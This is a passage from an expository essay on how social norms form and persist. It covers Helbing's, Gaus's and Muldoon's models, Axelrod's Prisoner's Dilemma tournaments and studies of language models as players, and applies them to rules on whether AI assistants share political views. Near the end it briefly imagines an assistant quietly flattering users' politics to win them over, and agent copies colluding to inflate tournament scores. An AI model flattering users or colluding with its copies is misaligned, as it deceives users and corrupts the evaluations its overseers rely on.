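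The distance over which agents can meet also matters. In the runs above, they could meet anyone within ten squares. When Helbing and colleagues cut this to one or two squares, with *B* at 0.4, patches formed in which nearly everyone behaved alike, while neighboring patches behaved differently. The borders kept moving, so one behavior might in theory take over after a very long time. Over a shorter period, an observer would see local agreement but no common norm.

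### How an unpopular norm wins

A behavior that most agents dislike can still become the norm. In one run, 80 percent of agents preferred behavior 1, but only a quarter of them started out doing it. The other 20 percent preferred behavior 2, and 90 percent of them started out doing it. Almost all agents ended up doing behavior 2.

Helbing and colleagues explain this by the minority's greater initial commitment, meaning the share of a camp that starts on its preferred behavior, not how stubbornly its members stick to it. Three quarters of the majority also started on behavior 2. Together with the minority, they made up 78 percent of the population, already above the 75 percent threshold. The minority didn't have to win anyone over, because most agents started out behaving as it preferred and few could gain by switching alone. The run is therefore better evidence of how an unpopular norm survives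 than of how one starts.

Helbing and colleagues also found that the average payoff rises from its starting level even when the minority's behavior wins. With random switches left out and partners drawn from the whole population, the average payoff per meeting goes from about 0.85 at the start to 1.10 under the unpopular norm. But it would be 1.18 if there were no common norm and all agents did what they preferred, and 1.40 if they all adopted the majority's behavior. Whether the unpopular norm counts as an improvement depends on which of these outcomes people compare it with, and the same difficulty came up when the eight A-types and I-types were divided.

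Punishment can bring about a common behavior even when *B* is larger than *A*. Helbing and colleagues compared agents that punish others for acting differently from themselves with agents that punish others for violating the punisher's private preference. Punishing different behavior established a norm more effectively, even though it can lead an agent to punish someone for doing what it privately prefers. When 60 percent of agents preferred behavior 1, punishment based on private preference could fail completely. When punishment maintains a norm, people's compliance is weak evidence that they have reason to accept it.

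### Moral monoculture

If Ana and Ben settle on R1 in the Reconciliation game, they both follow the same rule, but Ben still thinks R2 is better. Many philosophers would consider this second best, because they hope for what Rawls called a well-ordered society, whose members all accept the same principles of justice. Ben's dissent may also threaten stability. Gaus admits that the equilibrium may not look stable once the players have another option, such as trying to convert people to R2.

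Gaus nevertheless thinks Ben's dissent is valuable. Which rule is best depends partly on a society's circumstances, including its technology, economy and family life. If everyone decides the present rule is best and stops thinking about the alternatives, the society becomes a moral monoculture. Like a farm with only one crop, it may do very well until its circumstances change.

Gaus's example is sexual morality. Before effective contraception and antibiotics, strict rules against sex outside marriage may have served important moral goals, though they limited freedom. Nineteenth-century dissidents argued for more freedom anyway, so when medicine improved and women gained economic opportunities, people already had a developed alternative. Gaus suggests that societies with less dissent, perhaps including some Catholic ones, had more trouble adjusting and suffered more untreated disease as a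 result. He offers this as an illustration and doesn't measure how much the dissent helped.

Gaus adds that a society needs views that are far apart, since many small differences won't prepare it for a very different future. This is hard to reconcile with his point about polarization, because distant views also make it harder to settle on a rule now. A population with people at the extremes and plenty more in between could have that range of views and still settle on a rule, as the original nine players do.

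Copying may gradually remove the diversity Gaus wants to keep. *What Might Democratic Self-Governance in a Complex Social World Look Like?* (Gaus 2019) draws on research showing that people tend to imitate those who are prestigious or successful, and to do what the majority does. He thinks these tendencies make social rules more stable and let uniformity spread through a diverse society. Copying may produce a common rule sooner than individual judgment would. But someone who copies her neighbors hasn't asked whether the rule is acceptable by her own standards, and she may never develop a view that would be useful after conditions change.

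The nine-player game shows a gap in the argument about monoculture. Suppose all nine players have settled on M2, and then circumstances change so that everyone judges M1 far better. Nobody returns to M1, because the first to do so would be alone and earn nothing. Dissenting opinions don't help the group adapt if every dissenter has already changed her conduct and cannot arrange a joint move back.

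A few people who still practice the old rule make a large difference. If player I had stayed on M1, F would see one other player there and seven on M2, and she would join I once she valued M1 more than seven times as highly as M2. If G, H and I had all stayed, she would see three on M1 and five on M2, and would need to value M1 only about 1.7 times as highly. Gaus's polycentric order could preserve such groups, made up of people who had declined to join the general agreement, but everyone else would have put up with some lack of coordination in the meantime.

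## Muldoon's models of norms formed by expectation

The players in Gaus's nine-player game earn nothing from a rule that nobody else follows, so they have a practical reason to match one another. Many common behaviors have no such reason. Whole theater audiences often stand to applaud, for example, though it would do no harm if half of them stayed seated. A standing ovation of this kind is a descriptive norm, a behavior people follow because they expect others to follow it. Descriptive norms differ from shared habits, such as opening an umbrella in the rain, which people do whether or not anyone else does.

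Ryan Muldoon and several colleagues built two models of how descriptive norms form. In both, agents tend to do what others do, but they get no payoff for doing so.

### The standing ovation

Muldoon, Lisciandra and colleagues (2014), in *On the emergence of descriptive norms*, simulated a theater with 33 rows of 33 seats. All 1,089 agents start out seated. In each round, an agent who is still seated stands up with probability

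*P* = *σx* + (1 − *σ*)*q*,

where *x* is the share of the audience already standing and *q* is her own inclination to stand. The weight *σ* is her social sensitivity, which measures how much the crowd counts for her compared with her own inclination.

Suppose *σ* is 0.5 and *q* is 0.1 for everyone. In the first round nobody is standing, so each agent has a 5 percent chance of getting up, and about 54 do. That raises the chance for everyone else to 7.5 percent. On average, nearly half the room is standing after five rounds and more than 90 percent after nine rounds.

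The whole room always stands in the end, because agents never sit down again and their chance of standing never falls below (1 − *σ*)*q*. In the example, an agent has less than a 1 percent chance of still being seated after 100 rounds, even if she ignores the crowd's growth. The simulations could therefore only measure how long a full ovation took. Muldoon and colleagues ran each setting 100 times and found that a stronger inclination or a greater social sensitivity made everyone stand sooner.

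They then limited what agents could see to a 30-degree cone in front of them. When *q* was 0.1, the average time to a full ovation rose from 20.25 rounds to 59.47. Greater social sensitivity now delayed the ovation, because an agent in the front row sees nobody but herself and stands with probability (1 − *σ*)*q*. If *q* is 0.1, she takes about 14 rounds on average to stand when *σ* is 0.3 and 100 rounds when it is 0.9. The agents behind her watch the front rows, and the more they care about what others do, the longer they wait.

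### When the room stays divided

Real ovations often fail, so Muldoon and colleagues changed the model's rules. In one variant, agents grow more stubborn, and their chance of standing shrinks by a fixed proportion each round. If it shrinks by about 10 percent a round, it falls to a tenth of its original value after 23 rounds, and some agents never stand. The number standing at the end fell steeply when the chance shrank faster. It also fell when agents responded less to small groups, because large groups then formed less easily.

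Another variant resembles Gaus's thresholds. An agent with inclination *q* mostly ignores the crowd until the share standing reaches 1 − *q*, and from then on the crowd alone guides her. Someone with an inclination of 0.3 starts to follow the crowd when 70 percent are standing.

The most informative variant treats the two behaviors alike. Half the agents prefer one and half prefer the other, each starts with one chosen at random, and all can switch repeatedly. Complete agreement was "quite rare", though it became more likely as agents came closer to indifference and as their social sensitivity increased. More often, all agents did what they preferred. The most common outcome was a mixture, in which some agents followed their preference and others didn't. The unanimity in the original model therefore depended on all agents having some inclination toward the same behavior and being unable to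 switch back.

Muldoon and colleagues also tried audiences whose members differed in inclination and sensitivity, but the results were too similar to report separately. Gaus's cascades depend on such differences. But in the original ovation model, every agent has some chance of standing no matter how few others are standing, so nobody has to wait for a particular person to go first. Whether diversity helps agreement may depend on whether people switch at a definite threshold or become more likely to switch as more people do.

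### Looking for a rule

The ovation model assumes that people respond to crowds but doesn't explain why they do. In *Why are there descriptive norms?*, Muldoon, Lisciandra and Hartmann (2014) trace this response to the way people learn about nature. Someone who notices that a river floods with some regularity may build her house farther from the bank. Looking for regularities is so useful in general that people also look for them in each other's behavior, even where there are none.

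The model represents this reasoning with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence. The hypothesis is that a certain behavior is a norm. Before looking around, an agent gives it a prior probability *p*. She also has a view of how reliable other people are as evidence, which the model calls expected compliance, or *c*. This is the probability that someone follows the behavior if it is a norm, and also the probability that someone doesn't follow it if it isn't. If *d* is the number of people she sees following the behavior minus the number she sees not following it, her new probability is

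*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)((1 − *c*)/*c*)^*d*).

She adopts the behavior if this exceeds 1 − *s*, where *s* is her readiness to act on regularities she believes in.

Suppose Carol wonders whether brown has replaced black as the color to wear. Her prior is 0.4, and she sets *c* at 0.7 and *s* at 0.5. She sees ten people, six of them wearing brown, so *d* is 2. Then (0.3/0.7)² is about 0.18, and her new probability is 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.18), or 78 percent. This is above 50 percent, so she starts wearing brown, which gives anyone who can see her one more reason to believe brown is the norm.

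Carol's confidence depends only on the difference *d*, not on the size of the group. If she saw 51 people in brown and 49 in black, she would again be 78 percent sure. If she saw 55 and 45, she would be more than 99.9 percent sure, even though a 55–45 split hardly looks like a norm.

This overconfidence comes from treating each person as independent evidence. Suppose Alice and Bob are among the six in brown, and Bob changed color only because he had seen Alice do it. Carol counts them as two pieces of evidence when they amount to one. If she counted them once, *d* would be 1 and her probability would be 61 percent. She makes the same mistake over time. If the same ten people wear the same colors in the next round, she treats this as new information and moves from 78 to 95 percent. Muldoon and colleagues accept that people overreact in this way and conclude that the first to adopt a behavior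 have far more influence than others realize.

### What the simulations found

Muldoon and colleagues placed 1,089 such agents in the same theater, again with a limited forward view. No norm ever emerged when agents were barely willing to act on their beliefs, but everyone ended up following the behavior when they were very willing. Higher priors also made a norm more likely, and if agents started nearly certain that no norm existed, none formed.

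Very high expected compliance (*c*) made it harder for a norm to form, because when agents treated each other's conduct as strong evidence, a few holdouts were enough to convince them that there was no norm. Suppose an agent starts with a probability of 0.7 that a norm exists, will follow it at any probability above 0.3, and sees four people following the behavior and six not. If *c* is 0.6, her probability falls to 0.51 and she still follows it. If *c* is 0.9, it falls to 0.03 and she doesn't.

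These runs are hard to repeat exactly because Muldoon and colleagues don't explain how they set the starting mix of behaviors. They say that the agents' prior and readiness to act determine it, but all the agents had the same values for both, so by the model's own decision rule they should all have started out behaving alike. Muldoon and colleagues left diverse populations for later work, but predicted that differences between agents would slow convergence and let fewer norms emerge. Gaus found the opposite in some of his models.

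The main conclusion doesn't depend on those details. Muldoon and colleagues write, "In our search for rules, we create them." When people look for a pattern in each other's behavior and act on what they think they see, their behavior becomes more alike, and the pattern becomes real. Observers' beliefs have no such effect on the phases of the moon.

### Norms without approval

Carol's calculation doesn't include whether she likes brown, so she could think it ugly and still reach 78 percent. Muldoon and colleagues sometimes describe the prior as a liking for the behavior as well as a belief about it, but the two can differ. If everyone dislikes brown but expects it to catch on, the whole group may adopt it.

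A norm that forms from expectations is evidence of what people expected each other to do, but it may not show what they approve of. Gaus lets social evolution choose only among eligible rules, while Muldoon's two models include no test of whether a behavior is acceptable to the people who adopt it. To show that a norm is publicly justified, we would need separate evidence about those people's reasons.

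The ovation model suggests that such evidence is easier to find in what people do before they have seen others act, because their behavior then reveals more of their own opinion. A full ovation reveals little about the play, since the original model produces one whether *q* is 0.1 or 0.7. But if *σ* is 0.5, about 5 percent of the audience stands in the first round when *q* is 0.1, compared with 35 percent when *q* is 0.7.

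### Diversity and renegotiation

If a rule can spread by accident and outlast any support it had, people need a way to reconsider it. Muldoon's political philosophy provides one. In *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, first published in 2016, he argues that people differ in their perspectives, or ways of sorting the world into categories, as well as in their values. Frazer's review of the same title relays the book's example of a grocery store. A vegan looks for food without animal products, an observant Jew for kosher food and a dieter for food with few calories. There is no single best way to arrange the shelves, but a manager who consults all three will learn more than one who consults only the dieter.

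Muldoon regards these differences as a resource. People who see the world differently develop different skills and want different things, so they have more to trade. *Social Contract Theory for a Diverse World*, Scott's introduction to a symposium on Muldoon's book, gives the example of an adherent of traditional Lakota beliefs. She may care much less about a right to preach in public than about private access during rituals to Devils Tower, a sacred site in Wyoming. She might give up some other public good if climbers agreed to stay away at those times. Uniform rights rule out this exchange, even if both sides would gain from it.

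Muldoon's bargains are temporary. Groups try out different arrangements, other people copy the ones that work, and everyone can renegotiate as circumstances change. Muldoon calls this "justice as a trajectory", a phrase Frazer quotes.

In *Explorando tradeoffs na acomodação da diversidade moral*, a Portuguese translation of his 2017 article "Exploring Tradeoffs in Accommodating Moral Diversity", Muldoon (2021) explains why fair procedures needn't lead everyone to the same rules. When two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other choose a piece, and they will usually get half each. If they divide an avocado, a banana, a carrot and a date this way, the procedure is still fair, but the result depends on who does the dividing. Suppose the first person likes avocados and bananas best, so he puts the avocado with the date and the banana with the carrot. The second, who is allergic to dates,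 would have divided them differently.

Muldoon then adds the example of peanuts, which one person enjoys and another can't safely be near. A society could let anyone veto whatever harms them, or it could let people accept some harms in return for benefits elsewhere. Because people with different perspectives see different harms, vetoes could forbid a great deal in a diverse society, even though they sound like ordinary liberal protection. Trading harms for benefits leaves people freer but exposes them to things they consider harmful, and someone with a severe allergy could reasonably refuse the trade. Muldoon thinks that both approaches can be justified, and that a population's makeup will determine which one it prefers. If R2, under which an assistant gives a labeled political view on request, were disputed in the same way, some people would veto it and others would ask what they could get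 for tolerating it.

### Where Muldoon departs from Gaus

Gaus and Muldoon both expect acceptable rules to come from the people who live under them, but they disagree about how. In Gaus's game, players adjust to each other without negotiating, so player I loses 14 points when the group settles on M2 and gets nothing in return. If she could bargain as Muldoon proposes, she could ask for a concession on another rule that is worth at least as much to her as what she lost. Gaus thinks an eligible rule is fully justified once people converge on it, whereas Muldoon expects people to outgrow whatever they agree on.

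In his reply to Muldoon in Scott's symposium, Gaus doubted that one group's experiment could count as a discovery for everybody. If Alf gives a social arrangement 100 points and Betty gives it none, Alf's success with it won't persuade her. Experiments can teach people who already share standards, but a society also needs terms that people with different standards have reason to accept. Gaus therefore put justification before discovery, though he admired Muldoon's account of bargaining as a way to find such terms.

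Muldoon's introduction to Cosmos + Taxis' *Symposium on Gerald Gaus's The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2018) describes a puzzle that Kevin Vallier raised about Gaus's work. *The Order of Public Reason* treats public justification as an equilibrium, but *The Tyranny of the Ideal* argues that societies must be able to leave one equilibrium for another.

The most serious objection to Muldoon's alternative comes from Southwood, who argues in *Contractualism and radical pluralism* that a binding agreement gives people the assurance they need to make plans, and that constant renegotiation could take it away. Someone who accepts a burden today in return for a right next year can't count on getting that right if others can reopen the agreement in between. Muldoon replies to other critics in the symposium that people make mistakes and circumstances change, so they must be able to try again. That is a good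 reason to allow revision, but it doesn't restore the assurance.

Fixed terms between negotiations would help, but they would delay corrections. Frazer points out that political experiments put people at risk without their consent, and that a correction may come too late for the victims. A bargain that lasts longer gives more assurance to those who benefit from it, but everyone else has to wait longer to change it. Southwood also doubts that bargaining would extend to basic institutions. He might buy cheese from a supporter of the French far-right politician Marine Le Pen, but he wouldn't bargain with her over immigration policy.

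In the Bayesian model, if Carol sees six people in brown and four in black for ten rounds, she needs ten rounds of the reverse to return to her original belief. Renegotiating a rule doesn't by itself change what people expect, and those who learned the old rule thoroughly may keep acting on it for a long time.

### Learning from a few assistants

Most people form their expectations of AI by using it, and many of them use the same few assistants. These assistants correspond to the front row in the theater. If they all follow R1, the rule that an assistant keeps its political views to itself, users will probably conclude that AI systems behave this way.

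They may also become much too sure of it. Suppose a user starts with a probability of 0.4 that R1 is the general rule for assistants, and sets *c* at 0.7 as Carol did. One conversation in which an assistant withholds its view should raise that probability to 61 percent. After ten such conversations with the same assistant, she would be more than 99.9 percent sure if she counted each one as independent evidence. But all ten answers may come from a single decision by one developer, in which case she learns almost nothing about other assistants from the last nine.

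Users differ from Muldoon's agents because they don't produce the behavior they observe. Carol makes brown more common by wearing it, whereas a user who expects R1 doesn't change what any assistant does. Language models that infer a convention from a history of play are closer to Carol, since they both observe and act. Users' expectations affect assistants' behavior only if developers respond to them, for instance through complaints, ratings or surveys. A developer might adopt R1 out of caution, find a few years later that most users think assistants should keep quiet about politics, and take this as approval, even though its own decision could have led users to think so.

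The first round of the ovation suggests a better survey. Developers could ask people who have little experience with assistants, or let people try both R1 and R2 before asking which they prefer and whether they would accept the other. Long-time users of a single assistant may regard R1 as proper only because they have never seen anything else, so their answers would be much harder to interpret.

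## Axelrod's tournaments

The political scientist Robert Axelrod studied a game in which, unlike in the models described so far, any player can profit by breaking a rule that others keep. Around 1980 he ran two tournaments between computer programs to find out how to play it well. The same program won both, by cooperating with any program that cooperated with it. Later researchers found that its success depended heavily on which other programs took part.

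### The game and its winner

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In Axelrod's version, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player always scores more on a single move by defecting (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), but two defectors each score less than two cooperators. When the same players meet many times, defecting may lose a player more points than it gains, because the other player can retaliate.

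For the first tournament, Axelrod asked researchers who had studied the game to submit programs. He received fourteen and added one that moved at random. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself. A player earns 600 points in a match if both sides always cooperate, and 200 if both always defect (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). Tit for Tat, the simplest entry, had the highest average score, 504. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. Anatol Rapoport (not the Rapoport of the 2015 paper) submitted it.

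*More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reports on a second tournament with 62 entrants, who could all study the results of the first. Players no longer knew how long a match would last, so they couldn't plan to defect on the last move. Each pair met five times, in matches that averaged 151 moves. Anatol Rapoport resubmitted Tit for Tat, and it won again.

Axelrod thought Tit for Tat did well because it is what he called nice (never the first to defect), and because it retaliates, forgives and is easy to understand. It never outscores its opponent in a match, since it defects only after the other player has. It won on total points by scoring well with many partners.

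### A tournament with three strategies

A strategy's score depends heavily on the other entrants. Suppose Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate and Always Defect each play the others and a copy of themselves in matches of 200 moves. Against Tit for Tat, Always Defect earns 5 points on the first move and 1 on each of the rest, for a total of 204, while Tit for Tat earns 199. Against Always Cooperate, Always Defect earns 1,000 and its opponent earns nothing. Two copies of Always Defect earn 200 each, and every other pairing earns both players 600.

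| Entrants | Tit for Tat | Always Cooperate | Always Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1,399 | 1,200 | **1,404** |
| One of each, plus a second Tit for Tat | **1,999** | 1,800 | 1,608 |
| One of each, plus a second Always Cooperate | 1,999 | 1,800 | **2,404** |

With one player of each strategy, Always Defect wins by 5 points. If a second Tit for Tat is added, Tit for Tat wins comfortably, while adding a second Always Cooperate instead makes Always Defect's lead much larger.

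Axelrod also ran an ecological version of his tournament, in which successful entries become more common from one generation to the next. Suppose each of the three strategies starts with a third of a large population, and its share of the next generation is proportional to its present share times its average score. Always Defect grows to 36 percent by the second generation, but Always Cooperate shrinks, so there are fewer players to exploit. By the tenth generation, Always Defect is down to 8 percent. Although it wins the single tournament, it eventually disappears here, leaving about 79 percent Tit for Tat and 21 percent Always Cooperate. The replicator dynamics, an equation in which strategies that earn more than the population average become more common, describe a similar process.

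An ecological simulation only changes how common the existing strategies are. *The Evolution of Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1987) used a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates breeding, to create new ones. Axelrod wrote each strategy as a string of 70 letters, most of which said whether to cooperate or defect after a particular history of three moves. Twenty random strategies played against eight programs that represented the second tournament's entrants. More successful strategies had more offspring, each of which combined the strings of two parents, with occasional random changes.

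After 50 generations, most of the 40 runs had produced strategies much like Tit for Tat. But in 11 runs, the typical strategy did substantially better than Tit for Tat. These strategies defected on the first move to see how the opponent would respond, then exploited one of the eight programs and settled into cooperation with most of the others. Axelrod doubted that they would do well elsewhere. In an ecological simulation, they would gradually eliminate the program they exploited.

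In ten further runs, the evolving strategies played each other. Cooperation declined for about ten to twenty generations, because few strategies reciprocated it, and then recovered as those that did began to meet one another. A researcher who had stopped after ten generations would have seen only the decline and concluded that evolution works against cooperation.

### How the field decided the winner

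A single entrant could change who won the first tournament, as the table of scores reprinted by Rapoport and colleagues shows. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program finished second, 61 points behind Tit for Tat over 15 matches. Against Graaskamp's program, which came ninth, Tit for Tat scored 597 and the runner-up only 310. Without Graaskamp's program, the runner-up would have won with 7,197 points to Tit for Tat's 6,971. Without Downing's program, which came tenth, Nydegger's program would have won instead of finishing third. Axelrod himself called Graaskamp's and Downing's programs kingmakers.

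Tit for Tat's success also depended on the tournament's format. Rapoport and colleagues tried every way of dividing the 15 programs into three groups of five, with each group's winner going on to a final. Tit for Tat won only 11 percent of these tournaments, against 30 percent for Tideman and Chieruzzi's program. Tit for Tat would have come last if the ranking had counted matches won instead of points, because it never wins a match. But the eight nice programs, those that are never the first to defect, together won 99.7 percent of the two-stage tournaments. The change of format therefore weakens the case for Tit for Tat's first place much more than the case for Axelrod's advice not to defect first.

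Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the surviving Fortran code for the second tournament's entries to run on modern computers (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). They repeated the tournament 25,000 times because some programs make random choices and Axelrod had run it only once. Tit for Tat won 63 percent of the repetitions. A similar but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen, which can break out of cycles of retaliation, won 31 percent. The original runner-up fell to twelfth place, perhaps partly because Knight and colleagues corrected a bug.

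They then added programs from a modern library of 209 strategies. Tit for Tat kept first place with 177 of the 209 possible single additions and with about 61 percent of the possible additions of three. It is therefore hard to beat as long as the original entrants make up most of the field. Those entrants cooperated on 75 percent of moves, which is unusually high, and many of their designers had Tit for Tat in mind.

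When all 272 programs played together, Tit for Tat did not make the top 16. Borufsen's program came sixteenth, the best result for any original entry. Most of the leaders were strategies that researchers had trained by computer, and they did well partly by exploiting weak opponents. Adding a 1 percent chance that a move would flip also hurt Tit for Tat, even in the original field. Knight and colleagues point out that this test is somewhat unfair, because the original entrants might have planned for mistakes if the rules had mentioned them.

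Entrants can also collude, as the winners of a 2004 tournament did. That tournament had 223 programs, and competitors could submit several each. Programs from one team can recognize each other by an agreed series of opening moves, after which one defects and the others keep cooperating. The defector earns 5 points a move at the expense of its teammates' scores. A simulation of AI agents could have the same problem if many of the agents were copies of one model, since a high score might reflect how many copies took part.

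### Whether cooperation lasts

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everyone uses it, selection keeps out any others that appear in small numbers. In *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) proved that no strategy without random choices meets this standard. The three-strategy example suggests why Tit for Tat doesn't. Once Always Defect is gone, Always Cooperate earns exactly as much as Tit for Tat, so selection can't remove it. If chance then raised Always Cooperate's share to about half, Always Defect could invade again.

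Tit for Two Tats, which retaliates only after two defections in a row, does as well as Tit for Tat when everyone is nice. It can gain an advantage when a few players use Suspicious Tit for Tat, which defects on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move. Against Suspicious Tit for Tat, Tit for Tat gets stuck in alternating retaliation and earns 500 points over 200 moves. Tit for Two Tats ignores the first defection and earns 597, so it spreads.

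Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton had earlier called Tit for Tat evolutionarily stable. The two claims are compatible because Tit for Tat meets a weaker standard of stability when players are likely enough to meet again. That standard requires only that no single newcomer earn more against Tit for Tat than Tit for Tat earns against itself. Boyd later showed, in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, that a strategy without random choices can meet the stricter standard if players always have some chance of making mistakes. To do so, the strategy must be the best reply to itself after every possible history.

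Tit for Tat handles mistakes poorly. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they take turns retaliating and average 2.5 points a move instead of 3. Win-stay, lose-shift handles such accidents better. It repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0. If one of two players using it defects by accident, both defect on the next move, earn 1 point each, and then return to cooperation. In *A strategy of win-stay, lose-shift*, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) found that it did unexpectedly well in evolutionary simulations with mutation. Its weakness is that it cooperates with Always Defect on every other move.

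In 2012, William Press and Freeman Dyson described extortionate strategies, which cooperate just often enough to make it worthwhile for the other player to give in. One such strategy ensures that its surplus, meaning its average earnings above 1 point a move, is twice its opponent's. The opponent does best by always cooperating, which earns it 2.25 points a move and the extortioner 3.5. When two such extortioners meet, each can have twice the other's surplus only if both surpluses are zero, so each earns 1 point a move. Extortion therefore becomes less profitable as it spreads. In *A Twist in Evolutionary Game Theory*, Yandell reports on research in which a selfish strategy of this general type failed in an evolving population. When Knight and colleagues added extortionate strategies and related ones, some of them generous, to Axelrod's second tournament, one of the generous ones won.

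### Language models as players

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, entered language models in evolutionary tournaments against ten standard strategies, including Tit for Tat and a program that guesses its opponent's strategy from the opponent's moves. Most tournaments began with 24 players, two of each kind, and lasted five phases. After each phase, players with higher scores became more common. The models saw the payoffs, the history of the match and the probability that it would end after each move. They had to explain every choice before making it.

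The table shows what happened to the more advanced pair of models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

| Chance of ending after each move | Moves on which Gemini cooperated | Moves on which GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini players at the end | GPT-4o mini players at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

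Gemini's change of behavior makes sense. Against Tit for Tat, steady cooperation earns an average of 12 points and steady defection earns 8 when the game has a 25 percent chance of ending after each round. When that chance is 75 percent, cooperation earns 4 and defection earns 5.33. GPT-4o mini kept cooperating and died out. In another tournament, which also included Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, all three models cooperated on more than 90 percent of moves.

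These results are preliminary. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each condition only once, with small models that are now far behind the best ones. They call a 25 percent chance of ending a "sweet spot" for stability because no strategy gained or lost players in the run with the advanced models. But they rounded to whole players, so a strategy with two players had to score about 12 percent above average to gain a third. In a larger population, smaller differences in score would have changed the mix.

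Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models reason about the game instead of repeating what they have read. The models faced unfamiliar opponents, developed different styles and usually mentioned the opponent or the likely length of the match. In one case, Gemini wrongly calculated that a match with a 75 percent chance of ending would last four moves on average, and then cooperated. This is some evidence that its explanation influenced its choice.

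The models' moves also show that they weren't simply copying Tit for Tat. After defecting against a cooperator, Tit for Tat always cooperates next, but in the 10 percent condition Gemini did so only 20 percent of the time and GPT-4o mini 33 percent. Gemini behaved more like Grim Trigger, which defects in every round after its opponent's first defection.

The other arguments are weaker. Textbooks also cover Grim Trigger and the advice to defect when a game is nearly over. A memorized strategy can work against a new opponent, and different training could give two models different habits without either reasoning. Gemini's explanation for its mistaken cooperation included praise for Tit for Tat's record in repeated games, so it may have calculated the length of the match and recalled that Tit for Tat does well.

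Changing the game would be a better test. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the moves are called blue and yellow and a lone defector earns 4 points instead of 5. If the game has an even chance of ending after each round, the best reply to Tit for Tat is to cooperate when a lone defector earns 4 points, but to alternate between defecting and cooperating when it earns 5. A model that calculates its best reply should play the two games differently, whereas one that has only learned that reciprocity works would probably play them the same way.

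*GENSTRAT* (2026) moves further from textbook games by testing twelve models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on 50 games chosen to differ as much as possible from one another. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) instead examines the internal representations of a small DeepSeek reasoning model as it plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, which could help show whether the model's stated reasons match the process behind its moves.

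Other work suggests that the differences in style have lasted. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) finds that models from different companies and generations increasingly agree on how to compete but not on how much to cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes its results less vulnerable to luck by using 75 strategies, matches of 1,000 moves and 20 repetitions of each tournament. Some of the tournaments include a 10 percent chance that a move flips.

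The choice of opponents matters for language models too. *Not Yet* (2026) describes three tournaments of Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing limited resources among several contests. The tournaments differed only in who took part: humans alone, humans with a few language models, or equal numbers of each. People could submit a different strategy to each tournament. Humans outperformed the models, but the design would be useful whoever won, because it separates a player's skill from the effect of the opponents.

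### Why choosing a rule is a different problem

A tournament of this kind tests whether cooperation can survive exploitation, a question that also arises for AI rules. If all developers agreed on R1, under which assistants keep their political views to themselves, one developer could attract users by having its assistant quietly flatter their politics. The others might have to retaliate to keep the agreement going, or rely on outsiders to punish the offender, as in a later model of Axelrod's. But the same temptation would exist under R2, which has assistants give a labeled view on request. The tournaments may help explain how either rule could last, but they don't help choose between them.

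Tit for Tat can even prevent players from settling on a shared rule. If Ana starts on R1, Ben starts on R2 and both play Tit for Tat, they keep swapping rules, just as they did when both revised at once. If Ana always plays R1 instead, Ben joins her after one round, and she then earns 2 points a round while he earns 1. Ana gets the rule she prefers, and Ben still does better than if they had kept choosing different rules. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player who always cooperates is open to exploitation.

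The method still carries over, because a modeler can let several rules compete and watch which ones spread. The warning that results depend on which rules are entered carries over too. Suppose 45 percent of people start on R1 and 55 percent on R2, and nobody has a strong preference, so everyone soon joins the larger group and R2 wins. Now add R3, under which an assistant sets out the arguments on each side but gives no view, and suppose 15 percent of the population starts on it instead of R2. R1 now has the largest group and wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about R1 and nobody ends up following R3. A modeler who considers only R1 and R2 would miss this, so a claim about which rule wins should come with a test that adds other plausible rules.

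## Axelrod's norms game and models of enforcement

If one developer gains users by quietly breaking an agreement on R1, the agreement is likely to last only if somebody punishes that developer. But punishing takes effort, and everyone who benefits from the rule would rather leave it to someone else.

Axelrod took up this problem in *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), a few years after his tournaments. By his definition, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and often punish those they see acting otherwise. He built two simulations to test whether such norms can last.

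### The norms game

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, describe the rules of Axelrod's game and report the results of reimplementing it. Each of the twenty agents has a level of boldness, which governs how readily it breaks the norm, and a level of vengefulness, which is the probability that it punishes a violation it sees. Both levels range from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/7, and each agent starts with random values.

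In every round, each agent gets one opportunity to defect, meaning to break the norm. The program draws a random number between 0 and 1 as the chance that any given other agent would see the defection. The agent defects if its boldness is higher than that chance. It then gains 3 points, and each of the other 19 agents loses 1. Any agent that sees the defection can punish it, in which case the defector loses 9 points and the punisher loses 2.

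A generation lasts four rounds. Suppose an agent has a boldness of 3/7 (about 0.43) and a vengefulness of 2/7, and its chances of being seen in the four rounds are 0.20, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.80. It defects only in the first two rounds. Suppose also that three agents punish it and that the others defect a total of 30 times. It sees seven of those defections and punishes two.

| What happens to the agent | Points |
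|---|---|
| It defects twice | +6 |
| Three agents punish it | −27 |
| The others defect 30 times | −30 |
| It punishes two defectors | −4 |
| Score for the generation | **−55** |

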